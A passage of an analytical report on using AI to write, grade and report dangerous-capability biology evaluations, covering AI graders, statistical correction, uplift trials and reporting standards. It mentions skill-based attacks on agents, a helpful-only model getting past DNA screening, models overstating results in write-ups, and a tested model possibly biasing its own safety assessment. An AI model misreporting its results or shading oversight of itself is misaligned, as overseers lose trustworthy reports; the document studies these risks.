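Researchers in other areas of AI safety have gone much further in letting AI write the tests. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks through "skills", the packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an AI agent. Claude Code designed the attacks and wrote a program for each one to check whether the harm had happened. Two other agents then ran every candidate from start to finish, and a reviewer agent read the records and threw out candidates with impossible goals or faulty checking programs. About 70% survived, leaving 879 test cases.

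One person checked 40 of the reviewer's decisions, covering 20 cases it had kept and 20 it had dropped, and agreed with 35 (87.5%). That is good, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. Most of the reviewer's mistakes were discarding sound cases.

A strict filter does little harm when an agent can write another hundred candidates overnight, but much more when each item took a rare specialist a day. If the same filter disagreed with experts on one in eight of the 7,000 biothreat candidates, there would be nearly 900 disputed decisions, and an expert would have to review many of them to find out which side was right.

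*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do harm while carrying out innocent office requests. Staff at the company Scale AI wrote its seed tasks by hand and kept those that led GPT-5.6 Sol into an unsafe action in two of three runs. Models then produced variations on the seeds, a separate model judged the output after each stage, and a final human audit cut the set to 110 tasks. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which covers safety, security and privacy, uses AI to write questions but takes the answers from outside sources that anyone can verify. It also excludes the model that writes the questions from the models it tests.

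These methods carry over to biology only in part. SkillHarm's checking program runs in an isolated container and can check within minutes whether a file is in a certain place, but the only comparable test of an explanation for a failed cell culture is to repeat the experiment. ABC-Bench comes closest to automatic checking because software can check much of a DNA design, but the final proof still required a laboratory. Taking answers from published sources also fails, because the most valuable biology questions are the ones whose answers nobody has published.

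Another limit is that a model writing both the question and the answer can only cover what it already knows, so the item is a weak test of whether a stronger model knows more. Having models write variants of human-written questions avoids some of this problem and is probably the most useful method to borrow, as long as a specialist checks any variant that changes the facts. In biology, *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a test of hazardous design tasks, had two computational biologists lead the scenario writing and used language models only as assistants.

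### Running out of hard questions

Test writers have to keep producing new items because models reach top scores on the old ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the publicly described tests common in model cards "saturate rapidly". The long-form questions that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific have also saturated, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) excludes them from its main risk indicators. ABC-Bench was already close to saturated on two tasks when it was published. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores on the robot task, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one on fragment design.

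Success on SecureBio's World-Class Bio often depends on insights that are unpublished or hard to search for. Experts score under 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than the previous OpenAI flagship. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 20 of the questions to novices and allowed six hours for each.

Questions that test such rare knowledge can come only from the people who have it, and SecureBio maintains a large network of specialists to supply them. AI can reduce the work required of each contributor. A virologist could describe a problem aloud for ten minutes, and an AI system could draft the test question, list the unclear points and send back three short follow-up questions. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much time this saves, but AI handles most of the steps after the initial idea reasonably well.

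It can't enlarge the group of people who have the ideas. Donoughe expects the supply of questions to run out once AI outperforms the best scientists, because experts will then be unable to write answers to questions that are hard enough. To get around this, SecureBio is working on tests that ask for predictions about experiments nobody has done yet and grade them against the results. Dyno's RNA task, which Anthropic uses, already works much like this. Such tests would shift some of the work from people who know the answers to people who run experiments, and AI could do most of the formatting. Donoughe concedes that the method does not suit new ideas, theories or judgements, whose value may take years to become clear.

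### Letting AI read the questions

A model with safeguards may refuse to work on hazardous items. Liu and colleagues worded the prompt for the screening task to hide its purpose, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 still refused it every time. In other tests, SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 refused between 35% and 90% of its questions on human pathogens and molecular biology.

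Those models were refusing to solve the problems, and they might refuse less often if asked only to fix the punctuation. Filters that react to the content would still block some of these requests. In SecureBio's check of its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. If similar filters applied to a formatting job, the most dangerous items would be the first to disappear, and the finished test would be milder than the one the experts wrote. The software therefore has to count refusals and pass each refused item to a person. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 items by 14 experts, has a similar step at scoring, where a program sorts every run into refusals, harness errors and real attempts.

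A helpful-only model would do the work, but the evaluator then has to guard it. The helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol found a way past a commercial DNA screening program on most attempts, although SecureBio considers the method inconvenient in practice. Anyone who can use such a model to format questions can also ask it for answers, so only a few people should have access, and someone should read the logs.

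The simplest way to reduce the exposure is to test on something harmless, as the Virology Capabilities Test does by leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Ackerman and colleagues object that this may misjudge the risk. A model's ability with a common bacterium does not reliably predict its ability with a dangerous one, because less laboratory guidance is public for the dangerous one but more may be public about the history of its use as a weapon. Their objection is strong for questions of knowledge but weaker for general techniques such as joining DNA fragments, which works in much the same way whatever the sequence.

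One version of their question set names real bacteria, another replaces every name with "[Bacteria X]", and a third also hides the places. As a compromise, an AI assistant could do all the formatting on the masked version, and a short script could put the names back on a secure machine. Masking won't help with a question that is dangerous even without the names.

Splitting the items among separate copies of the assistant works when the danger lies in the whole collection. Ackerman and colleagues published their categories and elements, but they restrict the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint. If a fresh copy handles each item with no memory of the others, no copy sees the sequence. The search for duplicates can't be split this way because it has to compare every item with every other. Someone also has to keep a record of which items belong to which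 task. Without it, a model that failed 75% of the questions might look safe even if its answers to the other 25% gave full instructions for one task.

For the remaining work, the best choice is probably an open model on an isolated computer, which keeps the questions on site. The open models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 seldom refused in the ABC-Bench tests. They are weaker than the leading commercial models, but correcting format does not require the strongest model. Their weights are already public, so the evaluator only has to protect the questions. SecureBio is stricter still with ABLE, its test of agents that use biological AI tools to enhance a pathogen, and reserves it for independent assessments instead of licensing it openly.

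A developer that formats items with its own model should also keep the transcripts of that work out of its training data, or its next model will be trained on the test questions.

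## Scoring answers with AI graders checked by experts

Marking answers can take more specialist time than writing the questions, because experts write each question once but must mark a new set of answers for every model. An AI grader could do most of this marking. Evaluators can trust its marks more when specialists have written down more of the judgement in advance and check a sample of the marks afterwards.

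### Three ways to mark an answer

The easiest way to score an answer is to compare it with a fixed one. A script does this for multiple-choice tests and capture-the-flag tasks, and an AI grader can do it for short written answers, where the wording varies but the content doesn't. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and an AI grader marked 400 short answers against reference answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.97 between the AI and one person, 0.93 between the AI and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. But the graders didn't have to judge hazard, because the right answers were already written down.

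A laboratory protocol can be right in many ways, so grading one requires a rubric and, traditionally, a specialist to apply it, which is slow. For *SciHazard*, a test of whether models give harmful help in 12 fields of science and social science, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had three PhD candidates from the relevant field mark each of 173 answers. Before giving marks, the markers checked the claims against the literature and patents, wrote out what the answer would enable someone to do, and looked for points where the plan would fail. This took an average of 1.47 hours per answer, and each of two rounds of review added 0.62 hours. The total was at least 470 hours, for a set only slightly larger than TroubleshootingBench.

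The third way is to have an AI apply the rubric. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a set of 149 tasks that ask a model to extend or modify a published laboratory protocol, is an example of current practice. GPT-5.6 Terra grades every answer. It receives the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, so that a good answer on one criterion can't raise the score on another. *BenchBench-Protocol* compared two grader models and found no significant difference in the scores.

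### The expert's judgement moves into the rubric

An expert who grades by hand can judge whether a missing step matters in each answer, but with an AI grader the expert has to decide this in advance. For the biology test in the research organisation RAND's autograder study, doctoral-level biologists listed between 1 and 22 things that a good answer to each question should contain. The grader only has to check whether each item is present, which requires far less knowledge of biology than choosing the items.

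AI graders do very well when the rules leave little to judgment. Li and colleagues had three AI models vote on the severity level of each question in SciHazard, with levels defined by official control lists and by how openly the question asks for a weapon. Experts independently rated 360 of the questions. They chose the same level as the models in 91% of cases and never differed by more than one level.

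AI graders and human markers agree less when a rubric leaves more to judgment. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which has 2,593 criteria for judging long research reports, compared the two on each criterion. When each criterion was marked yes or no, agreement reached 0.72 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, at least 12 points short of the best agreement between people. Allowing partial credit lowered it by about 20 points. A hazard rubric should therefore use questions like "does the answer give a workable temperature?" rather than "how practical is the answer?", although someone then has to know which temperatures work.

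Even scoring rules that look clerical can involve a major judgement. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing models' dangerous capabilities, tested how well models resist a simulated attacker who keeps pressing for help with chemical or biological harm. Some models often returned empty replies, probably because a filter outside the model had removed the text. *FUSE* counted these replies as refusals, which gave Claude Opus 4.8 a resistance score of 99.6 out of 100. Scoring conversations with no reply at all as zero would have given it 23.7. Neither rule is obviously right, because a filter protects the public but hides from evaluators what the model would have written.

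A grader that sticks to a rubric will also mark down a model's answer if it uses a working method that the rubric's author never considered. This matters more as models improve, because an assessment of novel weapons needs to find unexpected methods that work.

### What RAND found

*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published by the nonprofit RAND in June 2025, was one of the first tests of an autograder on hazardous biology. The researchers asked 11 models factual questions and had them write step-by-step protocols for common laboratory techniques that could be used to make a stand-in for a biological threat. An autograder marked the answers using the team's rubrics. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest, and models with better general reasoning tended to score higher.

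In preliminary checks, the autograder performed on par with human experts. Persaud and colleagues still asked for a more rigorous study of its accuracy before anyone draws firm conclusions, and they listed the order of steps and the clarity of the rubrics among the problems they had yet to solve.

Their caution looks right given that the expert-marked set held just 48 questions, according to RAND's follow-up study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). Three biologists with doctorates marked the answers, which all came from Mistral-7B, a small open model. Weak models tend to make obvious mistakes, and a grader that catches those may still miss one fatal number in a fluent, almost correct protocol from a current model.

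Dev and colleagues used the same 48 answers to compare ways of prompting a grader. The simplest method, one prompt containing the experts' rubric unchanged, generally did best. With this method, GPT-4.1's marks differed from the experts' average by 12% of the scale. The marks of three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology differed by 19%, and the assistants cost more than a thousand times as much. Adjusting for differences between individual graders shrank the gap in accuracy to 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

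So the markers that the AI matched or beat were non-specialists. Dev and colleagues recommend replacing such markers with autograders, and they advise test developers to validate an autograder against domain experts before relying on it. The choice of grader also mattered. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 26% with the single prompt and by about 16% when it marked one item at a time, whereas GPT-4.1 did no better marking items separately. Today's models are much stronger than any of these and should follow a rubric better, but we can't tell from RAND's figures how much better.

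### Newer comparisons on hazardous science

Li and colleagues built a more elaborate grader for SciHazard. It scores each answer from one to four on executability, or how close the answer comes to a procedure that would work, and on net-new risk, or how much it adds to what the public can already find. For executability, an AI model writes a ten-item checklist from the question and a web search, without seeing the answer, and flags the items without which the whole procedure fails. For net-new risk, it picks out up to ten technical claims in the answer and searches for each one. Fixed rules turn the findings into a provisional score, which a final AI review can change by at most one level.

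With this approach, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.76 on executability and 0.72 on net-new risk, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. When simply asked for a mark, the same model reached 0.55 and 0.40. The experts agreed with one another at 0.82 and 0.78, so the AI came fairly close to them. The paper's headline claim, a 90% improvement over the strongest rival method, is less informative because Li and colleagues measured every method against a composite score of their own design, which the rival methods were not built to predict.

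RAND found that splitting up the marking rarely helped, but SciHazard found that it helped a lot. The most likely explanation is that RAND's graders had a detailed list from biologists, while SciHazard's simple graders had only general definitions and no way to look anything up. SciHazard's extra steps supplied the missing facts, but they also mean that no expert wrote the checklist for any particular question. The 173 expert-marked answers are therefore the main safeguard against a checklist that omits a crucial step.

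Li and colleagues tested for that weakness by altering critical values, such as temperatures and concentrations, in answers to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures would no longer work. The SciHazard score fell by 27% on average, while scores from graders that gave a single overall mark hardly changed. This is an improvement, but a 27% drop is small for a procedure that no longer works. Part of the score measures how new the information is, and a wrong temperature may not lower that part. An evaluator who wants to know whether a protocol works should use the executability mark alone.

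The results from FUSE are less encouraging. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety marked 50 answers to hazardous questions without seeing the AI's marks or the names of the models. The AI grader put the answers in roughly the same order as the experts (a rank correlation of 0.63) but scored them an average of 18 points higher on a 100-point scale. For a single answer, the AI's mark could plausibly be anywhere from 14 points below the experts' to 50 above.

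On 50 of the longer conversations, where a high mark means that the model resisted well, the AI grader's marks were 24 points too high. Because the gap was widest for the conversations that the experts considered least safe, subtracting a constant would not correct the marks. Jin and colleagues therefore use their grader only to rank models, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also needs accurate marks.

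The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, which probably explains part of the gap. In SciHazard, the same model reached only 0.54 on executability with the full procedure. It may also have favoured answers from GPT models. It scored them 7.9 points higher than the average of five graders from other companies, while it scored other families' answers 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. A developer that uses one of its models to grade another should check for the same effect.

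*LabCompiler* (2026), which tests how well AI turns laboratory protocols into instructions for people and machines, has a good design for checking AI graders. Two biologists independently mark each sampled answer using the same rubric as the AI grader. They don't know which model wrote the answer or what mark the AI grader gave. Hiding the AI grader's mark is important because a tired biologist who can see it will probably give a similar one.

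### A scoring program that failed in both directions

Scoring software can make mistakes even when it doesn't use AI. In SecureBio's DNA-screening test, which Anthropic plans to drop, software checks a model's designs for each of ten targets against five criteria. Every model that Anthropic compared got full marks on two of the criteria, so the models differed only on the other three, which concern whether the design would work. Anthropic is not confident that those differences are meaningful in practice, because the software may reject good designs and pass bad ones.

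The two faults partly cancel in the total, so the score can look reasonable while many individual marks are wrong. They matter much more when a decision rule needs every mark to be right. Anthropic's lower level of concern requires a model to meet all five criteria for all ten targets with at least one method. If the program wrongly rejected one good design in ten, a model that designed all ten correctly would meet that requirement on a single attempt only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so it would usually look less worrying than it is.

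Building the designs would reveal such errors definitively, but nobody should build dangerous ones. The best substitute is to have a specialist read some of the designs that passed and some that failed. The evaluator could then estimate how often each kind of error occurs and decide whether to repair the scoring or abandon it.

### Correcting AI marks with a small expert sample

Bias in a grader matters most when a score is close to a threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 counts as notable, so two points of misplaced credit would have changed the result. (Little depended on it in this case, since Anthropic was already treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities.)

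Statisticians have a way to remove the average bias without having experts mark everything. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to work by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, who named it prediction-powered inference. The AI marks a large number of answers, N. Experts and the AI both mark a smaller number of other answers, n, drawn at random from the same mix. The average difference between the experts' marks and the AI's on the small set corrects the AI's average on the large one:

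Estimate = mean AI mark on the N answers + mean of (expert mark − AI mark) on the n answers

Variance ≈ Var(AI mark) / N + Var(expert mark − AI mark) / n

The variance measures how much the estimate would vary if the evaluator repeated the exercise with new answers. Its square root is the standard error, and about twice that gives a 95% margin. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average for any sizes of the two sets, and derives this variance for pass-or-fail marks.

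Suppose the AI marks 2,000 answers as pass or fail and passes 40% of them, and experts mark another 200. The variance of a single AI mark is the pass rate times the fail rate, or 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The sampling variance of the AI's pass rate is therefore only 0.24 / 2,000 = 0.00012.

The second term depends on how often the AI and the experts disagree. Suppose they disagree on 15% of all answers, with the AI passing 10% that the experts would fail and failing 5% that they would pass. The net over-credit is 0.05, so the corrected pass rate is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. The difference between the two marks is −1, 0 or +1, and its variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the net over-credit, or 0.15 − 0.0025 = 0.1475. Dividing by 200 gives about 0.00074, six times the first term.

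The total variance is about 0.00086. With expert marks alone and a pass rate of 0.35, the variance would be 0.2275 (0.35 × 0.65) divided by the number of marks, so matching that total would take about 265 expert marks. The AI's 2,000 marks have therefore given the evaluator the equivalent of 65 more expert marks.

If the AI and the experts instead disagree on only 3% of answers, with a net over-credit of 0.01, the first term stays the same but the second falls to about 0.00015. The 200 expert marks are then worth about 880.

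| | 15% disagreement, net over-credit 0.05 | 3% disagreement, net over-credit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected pass rate | 35% | 39% |
| 95% margin, 200 expert marks alone | ±6.6 points | ±6.8 points |
| 95% margin, with 2,000 AI marks added | ±5.7 points | ±3.2 points |
| Number of expert marks that would do as well | about 265 | about 880 |
| The same, with the AI marks weighted optimally | about 350 | about 995 |

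The saving depends mainly on how closely the AI's marks agree with the experts', and marking more answers with the AI is a poor substitute for that agreement. At 15% disagreement, even an unlimited number of AI marks would make the 200 expert marks only as informative as about 310. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) states more generally that the uncertainty from the human sample depends on the remaining gap between the human's answer and the AI's. Evaluators should usually spend money on a better rubric or grader before a larger run.

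If the AI and the experts disagreed on more than about 21% of answers in the first example, the simple correction would do worse than ignoring the AI's marks. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the AI's marks a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they track the experts'. The last row of the table uses the best possible weights, about 0.6 and 0.85. An evaluator has to estimate the weight from the 200 expert marks, so the real gain would be slightly smaller.

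Very small expert samples are a problem for both versions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for these corrections, sets a minimum of 15 expert-marked items and reports no AI-judge statistics below it. Above that minimum, the corrected tests kept false alarms at the intended rate in the paper's simulations, which ran about 3.7 million trials with biased and noisy AI graders.

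The method has conditions that an evaluator can easily break. The expert-marked answers have to come from the same model and the same kinds of question as the rest. A correction worked out on one model may be wrong for its successor, which makes different mistakes. The formula also assumes the experts' marks are correct, so any disagreement among them adds to the error. Finally, it assumes the answers are independent. Only 162 of the 200 harm questions in FUSE, for example, were distinct, and near-copies add less information than distinct questions do.

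### Finding the rare, severe mistake

An average pass rate is a poor guide to the worst answer. Even a low disagreement rate of 3% means about 60 wrong marks among 2,000 answers. In the example above, about 20 of these are answers that the AI failed and an expert would have passed. If one of the 20 contained the piece of advice that a weapons project usually lacks, correcting its mark would raise the average by only 0.0005, too little to notice.

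Before grading, SciHazard's software sorts refusals from real answers. Li and colleagues checked 500 of these decisions by hand and found 498 correct. In both of the wrong ones, the model had placed real technical content inside a long safety preamble. So although the sorting was 99.6% accurate, both errors were of the kind that matters most. FUSE is more prone to this error because its scoring looks for stock refusal phrases in the first 500 characters of an answer and counts any match as a refusal, so an answer that apologises and then gives help never reaches the grader.

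Random checking is a poor way to catch rare, severe misses. If a severe miss occurs once in 1,000 answers, a random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including one. Even if experts find no severe misses in the 200, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 30 answers in 2,000.

It is better to send experts the answers where a miss is most likely or would do most harm. Good candidates are:

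- answers that two graders from different companies mark very differently
- long answers that the software has labelled as refusals
- answers with a low total that nonetheless contain the steps the rubric calls essential
- answers that the AI grader declined to mark, since it may decline the most hazardous ones

A cheap AI scan can collect all of these. Suppose it flags 100 of the 2,000 answers and catches four out of five severe misses. If experts read those 100, plus 100 chosen at random from the other 1,900, they have about an 81% chance of reading any given severe miss, compared with 10% if they read 200 chosen purely at random. An evaluator has to measure how many severe misses a real scan catches, for instance by planting a few known examples among the answers.

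The random half of the sample is still necessary because it is the only protection against misses that the scan doesn't recognise, and it keeps the overall estimate unbiased. To estimate the average, the evaluator weights each expert correction by the number of answers it represents, which is 1 for a flagged answer and 19 for an unflagged one. If disagreements are spread evenly, the average becomes somewhat noisier, because a single disagreement among the unflagged answers now moves it by almost a full point instead of half a point.

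The evaluator also has to write down the rule for selecting answers before the experts start reading, because most versions of the correction assume that the choice of answers doesn't depend on marks already seen. An expert who finds something alarming should read more answers like it, but those answers can't go into the average as if they were drawn at random. Newer versions of the method allow sampling to adapt to earlier marks, provided the software records the probability with which it chose each answer.

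When the experts find a severe miss, it makes sense to fix the rubric and have the AI mark all 2,000 answers again, which costs very little. The old expert marks then no longer give a fair test of the grader, because the evaluator has used them to improve it. The correction needs a fresh random sample, so an evaluator should hold back some expert hours to mark it.

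## Running human trials, analysing the data and drafting the report

Uplift trials take more labour than any other test in an assessment, but specialists do little of it. Most of the hours come from participants and the staff who recruit them, keep the groups apart and record what they do. AI can do much of the staff's work, along with most of the statistics and drafting. Experts still have to make a few choices that seem administrative, such as whether a dropout counts as a failure.

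### Where the labour in a trial goes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of its kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

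The team advertised at universities, on social media and at community events, and accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It needed an ethics board's approval and each person's written consent. Everyone took biosafety training and four hours of instruction in using language models before the sessions began. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, about 22,600 hours in total.

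The team then had to keep the comparison fair for eight weeks. The groups worked in separate spaces on laptops the team supplied, and firewalls kept the internet group away from AI tools. An independent statistician assigned people to groups with a program that used a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can confirm that nobody altered the assignments. Participants used nicknames. Two couriers, who took no part in the measuring or analysis, collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both groups before testing them.

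The other trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, needed no laboratory. Its 57 novices answered questions from eight test sets on computers, some with language models and some with only the internet. If every attempt had run to its time limit, the trial would have taken about 1,240 hours, roughly a twentieth of the laboratory trial's total. Participants earned $28 an hour, or $50 for tasks involving programming. Every 30 minutes they recorded their best answer and how confident they were in it. The platform logged every question they put to a model, except those to Google's Deep Research tool, whose reports they had to export and upload by hand.

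The two trials gave different results. On the computer tasks, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Both trials used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger, so the trials are now more useful for learning how to run a trial than for estimating the current risk.

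### Which of these jobs AI can do

AI can already do most of the administrative work. It can draft the advertisements and screening forms, build the timetable, remind people of sessions and spot gaps in the logs while there is still time to fill them. It can also test the trial's controls, for example by trying to reach a chatbot from a participant's laptop. Four people in the laboratory trial's internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, but more widespread use would have made the models look less useful than they were.

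In the computer trial, the researchers accidentally left a required section out of one prompt for the human participants. Three of the ten marking criteria depended on that section, so they had to score people on the other seven, and the comparison with models for that prompt is no longer exact. A language model could have cheaply compared the human and model versions of each task before the first session, and would probably have caught the omission.

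AI is less dependable at labelling what participants wrote. In the computer trial, language models tagged participants' comments for things like frustration or a model's refusal to answer, without knowing which group the comments came from. They tagged at least one refusal for 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no model to use. Some of these participants may have been writing about AI in general, but the figure is high enough that a person should check a sample of the tags before anyone relies on them.

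Vetting matters when a trial gives people unfiltered models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months, Anthropic's blocking filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. Anthropic had left the vetting to outside vendors, and now says many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". AI can check an applicant's documents and employment history, but a security officer should decide who gets access.

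Anthropic's clean-up also split a large reading job between AI and staff. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web does not mention staff checking a sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag, so it is unclear how much misuse the model missed.

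The participants have to be human, because in the computer trial a model working alone scored differently from novices using models. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%, so testing only the model would have overstated what the novices could do with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices using models did better, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model alone. An AI playing a novice can't pipette, and it would have to misuse good answers the way real beginners do, which nobody has shown it can.

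### Fixing the analysis before the results arrive

Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can nearly always find some version that gives a striking result. The usual protection is to register a plan in advance that fixes the outcome, comparison, sample size and exclusions. In the laboratory trial, the main outcome was completing all three core tasks, and the two groups were compared as the statistician had first assigned them. Under the plan, people who dropped out counted as failures. A supporting analysis would cover only those who attended at least 35 sessions or finished every task early.

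Once these choices are written down, AI can write the analysis code, and anyone can check it. The simplest check is to run it on invented data with a known effect and see whether it finds that effect. Two AI systems can also write the analysis separately from the same plan, and any difference in their numbers means that one of them made a mistake or the plan is ambiguous. Hong and colleagues finished their code before learning who was in which group and published it with the plan.

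The choice of analysis cannot be checked this way, because there is no known right answer to compare it with. One example is the cell culture task, in which participants had to keep human cells alive and growing.

| People counted | Succeeded with models | Succeeded without | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to a group | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 0.059 |
| Only those who met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (63%) | 0.025 |

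The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large in the models' favour if the models made no difference. By convention, a P value under 0.05 counts as statistically significant. So the trial showed uplift on this task under the second analysis but not under the first.

Both analyses are defensible. Counting everyone keeps the groups comparable, because chance alone decided who was in each. Counting only the people who stayed seems closer to the threat, since a determined attacker wouldn't quit after three weeks, but people who persist with a model may differ from people who persist without one. Hong and colleagues had named the first analysis as the main one in advance, so the trial's main result is not significant. The second result is fragile because they tested only for an effect in the models' favour. A test for an effect in either direction would have given a P value of about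 0.05, the threshold for significance.

A computer can calculate a trial's sample size, but someone must first estimate how often people will succeed. The researchers assumed that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them, which called for about 75 people per group. Subject specialists and experienced forecasters, asked separately, guessed 12% without models and 27% with them. The actual rates were 6.6% without and 5.2% with. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A report that described "no significant difference" as "no uplift" would therefore be wrong. When the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

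Plans also change for good reasons. After the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group, the researchers cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little material to reach it. Software can timestamp such a change and include it in the report, but a biologist has to judge whether reaching the lower mark still counts as producing a virus.

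### A reporting standard that logs can mostly fill

Model reports often leave out basic facts about how the developer ran its tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of a model's chemical or biological capabilities. The standard covers question-based tests, with preliminary guidance on uplift trials in an appendix. It grades only the reporting, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

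STREAM has 23 fields for a test with an AI grader and a human baseline. By a rough count, AI could fill in 16 of them from the test files and logs.

| Part of STREAM | What AI can fill in | What a person must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | A sample question with the model's answer | The threat the test relates to, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and whether the sample is safe to print |
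| Test construction and grading | Number and type of questions, scoring method, grader model, agreement with human graders | How specialists arrived at the scoring rules |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and budgets | The reasons for those settings |
| Model performance | Average and best scores, margins of error, number of runs, results under other settings | Very little |
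| Human baseline | Who took part, their scores, the time and resources they had | Whether they are the right people to compare with |
| Interpretation | How long the evaluators had to study the results before release | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, forecasts, and disagreements |

Tired drafters make mistakes in the same fields of a report that AI can fill. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which had described a change to one test's grading that the published runs had not used. The alignment risk was also "low" in the card's summary but "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic also corrected its card for Claude Mythos Preview, which had attributed Claude Opus 4.6's words to Mythos Preview. A program that compares every sentence of a draft with the logs, and the summary with the body, should find errors like these before publication.

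When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from it instead. AI can prepare the material for that body, but a specialist has to decide what to include.

### How well AI writes up research

The evidence on open-ended reports is less encouraging. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. A model that did the same when drafting a capability report could make weak evidence of safety sound strong.

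A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI tested six newer models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

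If a model misses the one alarming answer among 2,000, it will write a tidy report about the average answer, and if it prefers its own work, it is a poor judge of whether its draft is better than an expert's. But these weaknesses appeared in research tasks, and filling in STREAM is much easier because someone else has already decided what belongs in the report. That is a good reason to give AI a form to complete instead of asking it to write a report from scratch.

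People also overstate results. The computer trial's headline claim is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval given with that figure is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so they were roughly three and a half times as accurate. The abstract also says that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting risky information despite the models' safeguards, but these were the participants whose comments gave no sign of difficulty, and none of the suggested topics for those comments mentioned safeguards. An AI reviewer with the full paper and a list of such errors could catch both problems.

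### When the drafter is the model under test

Claude already writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its products, so a Claude model is the obvious choice to draft an assessment of the next Claude. That creates a conflict of interest. An unrelated drafter's mistakes should fall in both directions and partly cancel, but those of the tested model, or of a related model trained by the same company on much of the same data, may all lean towards making the model look safe. The model may fail to flag a dangerous answer if it treats the content as ordinary, and it may favour its own output, as Epoch's models did. In the worst case, it may have goals that a restriction would frustrate, which is worth guarding against even if it is unlikely.

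Anthropic tried using a Claude model to review the draft of its August 2026 *Risk Report*. It gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or needlessly redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic printed it as "Claude's review of this risk assessment". According to The Next Web, the review began with its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models."

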